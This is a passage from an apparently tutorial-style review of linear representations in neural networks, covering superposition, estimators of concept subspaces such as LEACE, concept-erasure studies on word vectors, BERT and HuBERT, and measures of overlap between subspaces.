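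Correlation between features is another reason their directions may overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. The usual account of superposition instead treats overlap as noise that the network has to filter out.

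The networks exploited this more when they had fewer dimensions. In a simpler experiment with 12 features, correlated like the months of the year, networks with very few dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with 6 to 10 dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and networks with 12 gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. In the Wikipedia networks, words with related meanings clustered together at 200 dimensions and less so at 800.

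The clusters returned at 800 dimensions when Prieto and colleagues added *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights. The penalty favors sharing directions because storing 10,000 words separately takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while projecting them onto 800 shared directions takes only 800. Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay and with plenty of dimensions. Many language models are trained with weight decay, so their correlated facets may overlap more than Shai and colleagues' experiments suggest.

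### The last layer and the layers before it

The arguments so far mostly leave out language models' training objective. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive linear structure from next-word prediction. In their model, a word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the text before it determines some of these and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

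As in the proof by Park and colleagues, the log-odds between two words are the dot product of the text's vector λ with the difference between the word vectors. Suppose the log-odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, whether the words are queen and king or woman and man. Then queen − king and woman − man have the same dot product with the λ of every such text, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those vectors. This assumption holds if the concepts are independent of one another, but it is a strong one for real text. For example, "The nurse said that" and "The general said that" both leave gender open, but with quite different odds.

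A second argument covers texts that settle the gender. The model should then give the wrong word a probability near zero, which pushes the dot product of λ with queen − king towards plus or minus infinity. Many difference vectors could do that, but if the text vectors stay fixed, the classification problem is the same for every male–female pair. Gradient descent then turns each difference towards the same widest-gap boundary that appears in the proof by Uselis and colleagues, so the differences become parallel. Jiang and colleagues found this structure in simulations even when they chose the dependencies between concepts at random. Their proof simplifies the loss, holds one set of vectors fixed while training the other, and assumes that every combination of concepts corresponds to a word.

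Like the proof by Park and colleagues, all of this theory applies only to the last layer. But in the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probes and steering for sentiment and political leaning worked best in middle layers. In a broad test of a 28-layer model that included truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, the best results were at layer 15. Clearly nonlinear representations were found most often in the last layer. The theory is therefore weak support for a split in a middle layer, where the evidence has to come from experiments.

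In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) model the inner layers. They track the cosine between a facet's step in one context and its step in another. For example, if the facet is tone, they compare the step from casual to formal for law with the same step for sport. A cosine of 1 means the tone direction is the same for both topics. Each step has a part that both topics share and a part that reverses between them. Let ν be the squared length of the reversing part divided by that of the shared part. If the two parts are at right angles, the cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

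For a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, they solve the training process exactly. The cosine ends at

(1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out)),

where ν_in describes the inputs and ν_out the outputs that the network learns to produce. Suppose the steps are at right angles in the inputs (ν_in = 1) and have a cosine of 0.6 in the targets (ν_out = 0.25). The hidden layer then ends with a cosine of 0.33. In a network with eight hidden layers, the last of them would reach 0.55, because greater depth brings the final layer closer to the targets.

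If the targets are only labels for topic and tone, ν_out is 0 and the cosine reaches 1 whatever the inputs look like. Networks trained on clean labels for a facet are therefore good candidates for a split. Next-word prediction has noisier targets because many different words can follow the same text, so Yang and colleagues expect a less clean split there unless the inputs are already well aligned.

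The cosine can also rise above its final value during training and then fall back, especially if the initial weights are small, so a partly trained model may split more cleanly than the finished one. Yang and colleagues prove that, for two common families of nonlinear functions, the vectors in very wide networks are never better aligned after the function than before it. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, they removed the nonlinear function from the block just before the vectors they measured. Alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested (such as English to Spanish), but the average accuracy of probes on new data rose by only about one percentage point.

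None of this explains why the cosine peaks in the middle layers, because in their linear theory it either only rises or only falls from the inputs to the last hidden layer.

### Common and useful facets

How often a facet appears in the training data also matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to Paris. For each relation, it tested whether a single linear function could turn the model's vector for each subject into its vector for the matching object. How well this worked correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training data.

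Linear relations formed consistently once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, though some formed at lower counts. A model can also learn a relation well without representing it linearly. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had learned both the capitals of countries and the chief executives of companies well, but only the first of these relations is typically linear.

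Nobody has established that frequency is the cause, or the only one. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) proposes that usefulness for prediction also matters. When a model has limited room, training on next-word prediction favors directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction, and in the simplest case it ranks them by the product of the two. A facet that appears in every text but hardly affects the next word would then rank low. The theory's predictions matched which directions were easiest to read in synthetic tests and in pretrained language models. In the general case, though, the theory predicts only which subspace is readable, and the directions inside it may not correspond to facets with names.

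Both results need some caution when the facet is tone. The relation between a country and its capital maps one vector to another, while tone is a property of a single text, so the thresholds of Merullo and colleagues don't transfer directly. The general expectation that rare facets are worse candidates for a clean split is more likely to transfer.

### Signs for and against a split

Most of the relevant conditions can be checked cheaply, before anyone trains a probe.

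| What to check | Favours a split | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A table of how often each combination of the two facets occurs in typical training text | All combinations are common, and neither facet predicts the other | One facet largely determines the other |
| How often the facet varies in such text, and how much it changes the next word | Often, and a lot | Rarely, or hardly at all |
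| The model's behaviour on unusual combinations | It handles them about as well as common ones | It makes more errors on them |
| What the model learned to predict | Clean labels for the facets | Noisy targets, such as the next word |
| Room, and training penalties | Few features active at once for the number of dimensions | Many active at once, or strong weight decay with correlated facets |
| The layer | A middle layer, where most experiments succeeded | The last layer, if the only support is a theorem about idealised training |

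The first two rows deserve the most weight for language models, because they concern the data and several independent results depend on them. The last row is a rule of thumb from past experiments and may not hold for a new facet.

The signs conflict for topic and tone. Both vary often in ordinary text and affect which word comes next, so a linear probe can probably recover each of them. But they are correlated; legal writing, for example, is rarely casual. The two subspaces will therefore probably overlap somewhat, with the largest errors on rare combinations. A test set without casual legal texts would miss those errors.

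## Finding the subspace of a named facet and checking what it contains

Several methods can estimate a tone subspace from labelled texts, but they give different results. Some find the pattern (b in the running example) and others find the filter (w). If topic and tone overlap, removing the filter direction from the embeddings can leave nearly all of the tone behind. It is therefore necessary to check both what the estimated subspace contains and what remains outside it.

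The procedure starts with texts labelled for tone and at least one other facet, such as topic, split into three sets. The first set is for estimating the tone subspace. The second is for training probes for tone and topic, both on the part of each embedding inside the subspace and on the remainder. The third is for scoring the probes. Estimators also fit chance patterns in their data, so a subspace can seem to separate tone from topic much better on the texts used to estimate it than on new ones.

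The best inputs are matched pairs, in which the same content appears in a formal and a casual version, because the difference within a pair comes from tone alone. Without pairs, the result depends heavily on the mix of texts. Suppose half the texts are about law and half about sport, 80% of the law texts are formal, and 80% of the sport texts are casual. In the 60° version of the running example, the average formal embedding is then 1.8a + b and the average casual one is −1.8a − b. The line between these averages is closer to the topic direction (21°) than to the tone direction (39°). Matched pairs differ by exactly 2b whatever the mix. If pairs aren't available, one can sample or weight the texts so that every combination of topic and tone counts equally.

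### Five estimators

**Paired differences.** Let dᵢ be the formal embedding minus the casual one for pair i, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D. The singular value decomposition D = UΣVᵀ gives orthogonal directions, the columns of V, ordered by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. The first k columns span the estimated subspace. In the running example every difference is 2b, so the first direction is b and accounts for all of the squared length. Subtracting the average difference first, as standard principal component analysis (PCA) does, would be a mistake here because the average is also 2b and only zeros would remain.

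**Class means.** Let μ_c be the average embedding of the texts with label c, p_c the share of texts with that label, and μ the average of all texts. The subspace is the span of the vectors μ_c − μ. With m labels it has at most m − 1 dimensions, because the sum of these vectors weighted by p_c is zero. A variant uses the covariance between the embedding and an indicator that is 1 for label c and 0 otherwise. This covariance equals p_c(μ_c − μ), so the subspace is the same. For the four texts, both versions give b.

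**Classifier weights.** Logistic regression gives label c a probability proportional to exp(w_c·x + o_c), where o_c is an offset. The subspace is the span of the weight vectors w_c. With two labels, only the difference between the weight vectors affects how the probabilities depend on x. For the four texts, that difference points along w.

**Linear discriminant analysis** (LDA) looks for directions u along which the classes are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. It maximises

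uᵀC_between u / uᵀC_within u,

where C_between is the covariance matrix of the class means and C_within is the average covariance matrix inside a class. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors of C_within⁻¹C_between. Among texts of the same tone only topic varies, so C_within = 9aaᵀ. This matrix has no inverse, but if we add a little noise to the embeddings it does, and the LDA direction approaches w as the noise shrinks.

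**LEACE** (least-squares concept erasure) comes from work on deleting facets. Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *LEACE* (2023) as a formula that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a facet while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It first *whitens* the embeddings by multiplying them by M = C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix. This makes the variance 1 in every direction. It then finds an orthonormal basis U for the class means in the whitened space, projects onto them, and undoes the whitening:

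P = M⁻¹UUᵀM.

The matrix P extracts the facet's part of a centred embedding, and subtracting that part deletes the facet. In general, P is an oblique projection. For the four texts, P = bwᵀ, so Px = (w·x)b = t·b. LEACE thus measures the tone with the filter w and subtracts it along the pattern b.

All five estimators use only embeddings and labels. Distributed alignment search instead chooses the subspace by how replacing its contents changes the model's output.

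### Deleting tone from the four texts

Suppose we train a probe for tone and delete its direction w by orthogonal projection. Only the first coordinate remains, which is 3.5 for the formal law text, 2.5 for the casual law text, −2.5 for the formal sport text and −3.5 for the casual sport text. The original probe can no longer distinguish the tones, since w·x is 0 for every text. But if we classify a text as formal when its remaining coordinate is above 3, we still get the tone right for three of the four.

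Deleting b by orthogonal projection instead leaves 3s(a − b/2). This removes the tone, but it also shrinks the topic part from a length of 3 to about 2.6 and turns it by 30°, because b overlaps with the topic direction. LEACE subtracts t·b and leaves 3s·a intact. It moves the embeddings by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 3.25 for the orthogonal projection.

A new linear probe can extract the same information after either of these last two deletions, because an invertible linear map turns one result into the other. But the deletions affect the rest of the network differently, because its weights were trained with law at 3a. LEACE is therefore more useful when the edited embedding goes back into the model than when it only provides features for a new classifier, where LEACE adds little.

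The guarantee against linear classifiers depends on the class means. A linear classifier's score is linear in x, so its average over a class equals the score of the class mean. Under a convex training loss, such as the logistic loss, spreading the scores around their average never lowers the average loss. So if all the classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. LEACE and the orthogonal deletion of b both make the class means equal, but deleting w does not.

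This guarantee is narrower than it sounds. In the unbalanced collection, where 80% of law texts are formal, LEACE leaves 3(s − 0.6t)a. The four kinds of text then lie on one line:

| Text | Share of the collection | Position along a after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, formal | 10% | −4.8 |
| Sport, casual | 40% | −1.2 |
| Law, formal | 40% | 1.2 |
| Law, casual | 10% | 4.8 |

Formal and casual texts both average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing about tone. But the rule "positive means formal" is right for 80% of the texts, and a nonlinear classifier with three thresholds classifies them all correctly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates the same weakness with two groups of two points in a plane, which a curved boundary can still separate after LEACE. The topic part is also distorted, since law is now at 1.2 or 4.8 depending on tone.

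### The attempt to remove gender from word vectors

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made the best-known attempt to delete a facet in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News articles. To find a gender direction, they computed the principal components of the differences between ten pairs of words, such as she–he and mother–father. The differences were not parallel, in part because words have other uses (one can "grandfather" a regulation). But one component explained most of the variance, far more than the leading component did for ten random vectors, so they kept only that direction, g.

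They then removed the component along g from each gender-neutral word's vector and rescaled the vector to length 1. For pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, they also adjusted the vectors so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. The edited vectors still performed well on standard benchmarks.

After this edit every neutral word has a dot product of 0 with g, so measuring bias along g will always show that the method worked. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender information remained elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 500 words with the strongest male bias in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used a clustering algorithm to split the edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier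 trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. A second debiasing method, which trained new word vectors to concentrate gender in one coordinate, removed less of this information, and the classifier still reached 96.5% accuracy after debiasing.

The classifier was nonlinear, but the clustering result shows that some of the surviving traces were linear. The boundary between two clusters of this kind is flat, so some linear classifier would also have got at least 92.5% right.

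This is because most words kept their neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### Four measures of what a subspace contains

Burin Naowarat, Hao Tang and Sharon Goldwater turn such checks into four measures in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. For a tone subspace, with topic as the other facet, they are:

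- *Retention:* the accuracy of a tone probe inside the subspace. At best, it equals the accuracy on the whole embedding.
- *Leakage:* the accuracy of a tone probe on what remains after deleting the subspace. At best, it is no higher than always guessing the most common tone.
- *Purity:* the error rate of a topic probe inside the subspace. At best, it is as high as that of always guessing the most common topic.
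- *Interference:* the error rate of a topic probe on what remains after the deletion. At best, it is no higher than on the whole embedding.

High retention and purity are good, as are low leakage and interference. For the four texts, with the best possible threshold in each case, the measures come out as follows:

| Subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line along w, orthogonal projection | 100% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
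| Line along b, orthogonal projection | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Line along b, LEACE | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Best possible | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The line along w is good for reading tone but bad for deleting it, while the line along b is good for deleting tone under orthogonal projection but bad for reading it. Most earlier studies would have missed one of these problems, because probing studies usually measured only retention and deletion studies measured only leakage and interference.

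### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first applied the measures to short biographies labeled with 2 genders and 28 professions, using one BERT embedding per biography. As a baseline, they used random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the estimated ones.

| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
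| Random subspace | 60.3% | 99.1% | 53.4% | 74.3% |
| Classifier weights | 99.3% | 98.7% | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Class means | 99.2% | 58.2% | 72.2% | 29.8% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 30.0% |
| Best possible | 99.1% | 53.5% | 74.7% | 30.0% |

(Retention can slightly exceed the "best possible" figure because probes in a small subspace generalise better to the test set.)

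All the estimators retain gender almost perfectly, so retention alone can't distinguish them. A new probe still gets 98.7% of genders right after the classifier's direction is deleted, which means another direction, at right angles to the first, must be almost as good for reading gender. "The gender subspace" may therefore not be unique. If several subspaces hold the same facet, a claim about the shape or angle of one need not be true of the others. Naowarat and colleagues point out that earlier work on the geometry of concepts mostly used estimators designed for retention.

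A facet can be readable from many directions even though LEACE removes most of it by deleting one. A reading vector only needs a nonzero dot product with the pattern b and a way to cancel everything else, and a space with hundreds of dimensions can have many such vectors at right angles to one another. Once the step along b is gone, none of them can be used to read the facet.

The other two measures show that the facets overlap unevenly. Deleting gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but deleting profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A probe in the profession subspace also got 73% of genders right, compared with 53.5% for guessing. A one-dimensional gender subspace has little room for anything else, so testing only whether it contained profession would have suggested that the two facets were separate.

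Fine-tuning a model on a task can make even a random subspace predictive. After BERT was fine-tuned to predict professions, a probe on a random 28-dimensional subspace predicted profession with 84.1% accuracy, the same as a probe on the whole embedding. High accuracy on a chosen subspace is therefore weak evidence that the subspace is special, unless it is compared with accuracy on a random subspace of the same size.

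The retrained BERT also shows why oblique projection is useful. LEACE and the covariance method find the same gender subspace, but LEACE's oblique projection onto it got 95.9% of genders right, while the covariance method's orthogonal projection got only 72.9%. This is probably because variation in profession, now much more prominent, distorted the orthogonal projection in the same way that topic distorts the dot product with b. LEACE's leakage also rose, from 58.6% to 68.5%.

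### New speakers in HuBERT

LEACE guarantees no leakage for the data used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues tested how far this carries over to other data, using HuBERT, a model that turns speech into a series of embeddings, one for each short stretch of sound. The facets were the speaker and the *phone* (the speech sound, such as a vowel or consonant), which had 39 categories. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers, and trained and scored the probes on 40 others.

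| Facet and estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, classifier weights | 87.0% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 22.6% |
| Phone, LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
| Phone, best possible | 87.8% | 7.8% | 97.3% | 20.1% |
| Speaker, class means | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Speaker, LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |
| Speaker, best possible | 79.9% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 12.2% |

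LEACE did well on phones, though a probe could still identify 29.6% of them after the deletion, almost four times the chance rate. It did much worse on speakers. The subspace that separates one group of 40 speakers held only part of what separates another group, and more speaker information remained outside it than inside. When the researchers estimated the speaker subspace from the same data that trained the probes, the probes identified speakers no better than chance, so a test on that data alone would have missed the failure.

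Comparing the subspace spanned by the speakers' class means with the one found by LEACE also shows why whitening helps. Phones could be predicted from the class-mean subspace with an error rate of only 38.7%, compared with 88.3% for the LEACE subspace, so the class-mean subspace held much more information about phones. Because of this advantage, LEACE is now used to find subspaces as well as delete them. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) uses it to find where HuBERT represents timing within a word, because whitening stops directions with large variance from dominating the estimate.

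### Choosing the number of dimensions

For a facet with two values, one dimension is the natural starting point. For m values, the class means give at most m − 1 dimensions. With paired differences, one can compare the singular values with those of random vectors, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and keep the directions whose singular values are clearly larger. But neither rule guarantees that the subspace works on new data.

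A more reliable method is to vary the number of dimensions and score each subspace on held-out data. Naowarat and colleagues did this for speakers with LEACE, on a larger collection of 1,172 people. HuBERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Purity (phone errors inside) | Interference (phone errors outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
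| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |

No row is good on all four measures. With 40 dimensions, the subspace contains little about phones but misses much of the speaker information. With 500, it captures most of the speaker information but also a lot about phones. Someone who wants to hide speakers' identities while keeping the words might accept 500 dimensions, since phones remain fairly readable outside the subspace. Someone who wants to compare voices whatever is being said would do better with 40 or 100.

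There is also a summary number, the *participation ratio*, which counts dimensions softly. For singular values s₁, s₂, … one version is

(s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Two equal singular values give a ratio of 2, while values of 10 and 1 give 121/101, or about 1.2. The ratio measures how evenly the variation spreads over the directions. It doesn't measure how many directions one needs to read or delete the facet.

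### How many dimensions does language take?

Estimates of the size of the subspace that encodes a text's language range from a handful of dimensions to half the space, even though language should be one of the easier facets to isolate because translations supply many matched inputs.

*Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) averages the embeddings for each of 16 languages in three speech models. The averages span 15 dimensions, under 2% of each model's total, and the method uses an oblique projection of the same kind as LEACE. Replacing the contents of this subspace with another language's average made two speech recognisers lose most of the sounds that the other language lacks. Changing the embeddings only along the line between the two languages' averages produced 97% of this effect, so one dimension is nearly enough to switch between a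 given pair of languages.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, prove that 30 extra dimensions, orthogonal to those for meaning, could in principle accommodate 7,000 languages. But in the small models they trained, language took up far more dimensions. In the one suitable set of models, the participation ratio of all the differences between translations rose to 50% of the available dimensions as they added languages. The language subspace also overlapped heavily with the meaning subspace.

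These figures measure different things. Averaging over each language keeps only the stable offsets between languages, and the differences between 16 averages span at most 15 dimensions. Differences between individual translations also include changes in wording and tokenization, which vary from sentence to sentence.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared both approaches on maths problems in eleven languages, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One subspace came from the language averages. For the other, they subtracted from each embedding the average over all translations of the same problem, scaled the results to equal length, and took the main directions. They then measured how much of a translation difference v lies in a subspace with orthonormal basis U:

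‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖².

On a second collection of problems, at the middle layers where this share was lowest, 10 dimensions captured 24–45% with the language averages and 30–46% with the second method. In one model, on new problems from the first collection, the second method's share rose from 48% with 10 dimensions to 74% with 100, while a random 100-dimensional subspace captured only 3%. Random directions are easy to beat, though. In two of the four models, the 10 main directions of the embeddings, found without any language labels, captured more than the language averages did, so a high share doesn't show that a subspace is specific to language.

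Punglia and colleagues also deleted each subspace and tested the result with two kinds of probe. A *frozen* probe, trained on the intact embeddings, had identified the language every time before the deletion. After they deleted the ten dimensions from the averages, its accuracy fell to 24–36% in three of the models but stayed at 95% in the fourth. A *retrained* probe, trained on the edited embeddings, identified the language at least 99.7% of the time in all four models. Using only the frozen probe would have made it look as if most of the language information was gone, just as checking only along g makes debiased word vectors look free of gender.

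Deleting the subspace of the languages' averages makes those averages coincide, but only on the problems used to estimate the subspace. The retrained probes worked on a different collection, where some differences between the averages evidently remained. Similarly, *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports that after LEACE, sentences from the languages used to fit it mix together, but sentences from other languages still cluster somewhat by language.

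### Concept hierarchies

Some facets have too many values for class means to work well. In a hierarchy such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia, each place belongs to the next, and a model encodes thousands of such links. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for a linear map from the vector for a member ("Osaka") to the vector for its group ("Japan"). They estimated it from how the model's later vectors change when the member's vector changes slightly. Inverting the map gives each group a direction in the space of its members. They fitted a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

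The maps were tested on whole branches left out of training. For locations, they were trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the group whose direction had the largest dot product with a member's vector was the correct one 52–93% of the time, depending on the domain. Using the average of each group's members as its direction instead gave 29–47%.

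The researchers then limited the number of dimensions that the backward map could use. Performance peaked at about 150–250 dimensions, which is far more than a single direction but a small part of embeddings with roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The score combined how well a member's group could be read with how well it could be changed. For example, subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany should make the model continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany".

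When Sakata and colleagues applied one domain's map to another domain, reading often still worked fairly well, but attempts to change the model's answer succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. The subspaces also differed more between domains than within them. However, the groups inside each subspace were arranged in a similar shape in every domain, so the model seems to organise its hierarchies similarly but store them in different subspaces.

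A tone subspace could be domain-specific in the same way. If it works for law and sport, a probe might still detect the tone of emails from it, but editing it might not change that tone.

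## Measuring whether two subspaces are orthogonal or overlap

Purity and interference use probes to check whether a tone subspace also holds topic information. Once we have estimated a subspace for each facet, we can also compare the two directly with a short calculation that needs no probes or further labels. The result means little until we know what two unrelated subspaces would give, and it changes with the choice of inner product.

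### Principal angles and the overlap score

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k *principal angles* between them, so two lines through the origin have one. The first is the smallest angle between any nonzero vector in one subspace and any nonzero vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors orthogonal to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of U_A and U_B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of U_AᵀU_B are the cosines of the principal angles.

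The *overlap score* is the average of the squared cosines:

overlap = (1/k)·‖U_AᵀU_B‖_F² = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k,

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones.

Two pairs of subspaces can have the same overlap score but different principal angles. The floor and a wall of a room are perpendicular in the everyday sense, but they are not orthogonal subspaces because they share the line where they meet. Their principal angles are 0° and 90°, and their overlap is 0.5. Two planes in four dimensions can also have an overlap of 0.5 with both angles at 45°. An oblique projection could separate topic from tone only in the 45° case, because those planes share no line.

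Scores from different papers are also not always comparable. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, so two lines at 60° score 0.5 instead of the 0.25 given by the overlap score.

### The overlap to expect by chance

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d. For k = 10 and d = 4096, that is about 0.0024. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the share of its squared length inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace averages k/d. The overlap score is the average of this share over the k columns of U_B, so its expected value is also k/d.

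*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average principal angle of 88.7° for random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions, which is very close to orthogonal. We should therefore expect two unrelated subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, so near-orthogonality isn't evidence that training pushed them apart.

The smallest angle between two random subspaces is lower than the average angle. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces with d = 4096, it is about 85°. To account for this, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) draws 1,000 random pairs with the same numbers of dimensions as the real pair. It counts two concepts as overlapping only if their smallest angle is more than 10° below the fifth percentile of the random pairs' smallest angles, and it corrects for the number of pairs tested.

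Published overlaps are often far above chance. For each of three concepts, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, took the ten leading directions of the embeddings of 200 sentences. Sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, political leaning and depression by 0.20, and sentiment and depression by 0.34. The three models they used have 2,304 dimensions (Gemma-2-2B), 3,584 (Gemma-2-9B) and 2,048 (Qwen-2.5-3B), so the overlap expected by chance is between 0.0028 and 0.0049. The measured overlaps are roughly 40 to 120 times larger.

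### Real sentences as a baseline

An overlap of forty times chance isn't decisive, because almost any two collections of sentences would probably overlap that much. Unlike random directions, the embeddings of real sentences aren't spread evenly over all d dimensions.

One reason is that embeddings tend to have a large average that all sentences share. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues define their ten directions without subtracting this average, so one of them is likely to point roughly along it, whatever the sentences are about. A single fully shared direction adds 1/10 to the overlap, more than half of the 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning.

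Subtracting the average fixes this, but the remaining variation still concentrates in relatively few directions. If it were spread evenly over only 50 dimensions, two random ten-dimensional subspaces of those 50 would overlap by 10/50, or 0.2.

*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, a follow-up by largely the same group, indicates how large this effect is. The researchers built 20-dimensional subspaces from neutral sentences such as "I watched the film in the evening", after subtracting the average. In Gemma-2-2B, these subspaces captured 10–12% of the squared length of the difference between a positive and a negative sentence on a new topic. Random directions would capture 20/2304, or 0.9%. Subspaces built from positive and negative sentences captured 36%, so they did contain something specific to sentiment, but 36% is only about three times what the neutral subspaces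 captured, though it is about forty times the random baseline.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces for the persona a model adopts, estimated separately in medicine, code, finance and sports. They overlapped by 0.513 on average, 657 times the chance level of 4/5120. Across the same domains, subspaces for writing style overlapped by 0.801 and those for topic by 0.455, so the persona overlap is only moderately higher than the overlap for topic.

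A fairer baseline is the overlap between two random sets of ordinary sentences, matched to the real sets in number, length and subject matter and processed in the same way. Repeating this with many random pairs gives a range of baseline overlaps. If sentiment and political leaning overlap more than nearly all of these pairs, they share something beyond what the random sets share. Neither of the two conceptor studies reports such a baseline, so an overlap of 0.19 could mean that sentiment and politics are related or only that both sets consist of short English sentences.

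Comparing scores between pairs is safer, because a shared average raises all of them. In the follow-up, the closer match between sentiment and depression held in all 168 combinations of model and layer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also found an overlap of about 0.50 between attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights, which are more closely related than sentiment and politics.

### The answer depends on the inner product

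All of these scores use the ordinary dot product. In the running example with the tilted tone direction, a and b are 60° apart, so their overlap is cos² 60° = 0.25.

Whitening the embeddings, as LEACE does, maps 3a to a vector a′ and b to a vector b′, so each text moves to s·a′ + t·b′. Because topic and tone are uncorrelated in the four texts, the new covariance matrix is a′a′ᵀ + b′b′ᵀ. Whitening makes this the identity matrix, so a′ and b′ must have length 1 and be at right angles. The four texts now form a square, and the overlap is 0.

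We can't learn anything about the network from this, because any angle other than 60° would have given the same square, as long as a and b don't lie on one line. The whitened overlap depends on the correlation between the facets in the data. In the collection where 80% of law texts are formal and 80% of sport texts are casual, topic and tone have a correlation of 0.6. Whitening then puts their directions at a cosine of −0.6, whatever the original angle, so the overlap is 0.36, the square of the correlation.

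### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues use whitening to choose an inner product for the last layer of a language model. Training doesn't determine the inner product, because transforming the word and text vectors together can leave every prediction unchanged, as with the queries and keys of an attention head. Park and colleagues instead start from the principle that concepts should be orthogonal if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but the changes from English to French and from English to Russian can't. An inner product that satisfies this principle is called a *causal inner product*.

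Finding one directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any concept that can vary freely of it. For example, learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options without leaving only one, and they take the simplest, which is

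⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. It is the ordinary dot product after whitening those vectors.

They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, such as singular to plural, male to female, and French to Spanish. They computed each concept's direction by averaging the vector differences between paired words. Most pairs of concepts had nearly orthogonal directions. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb endings or different pairs of languages.

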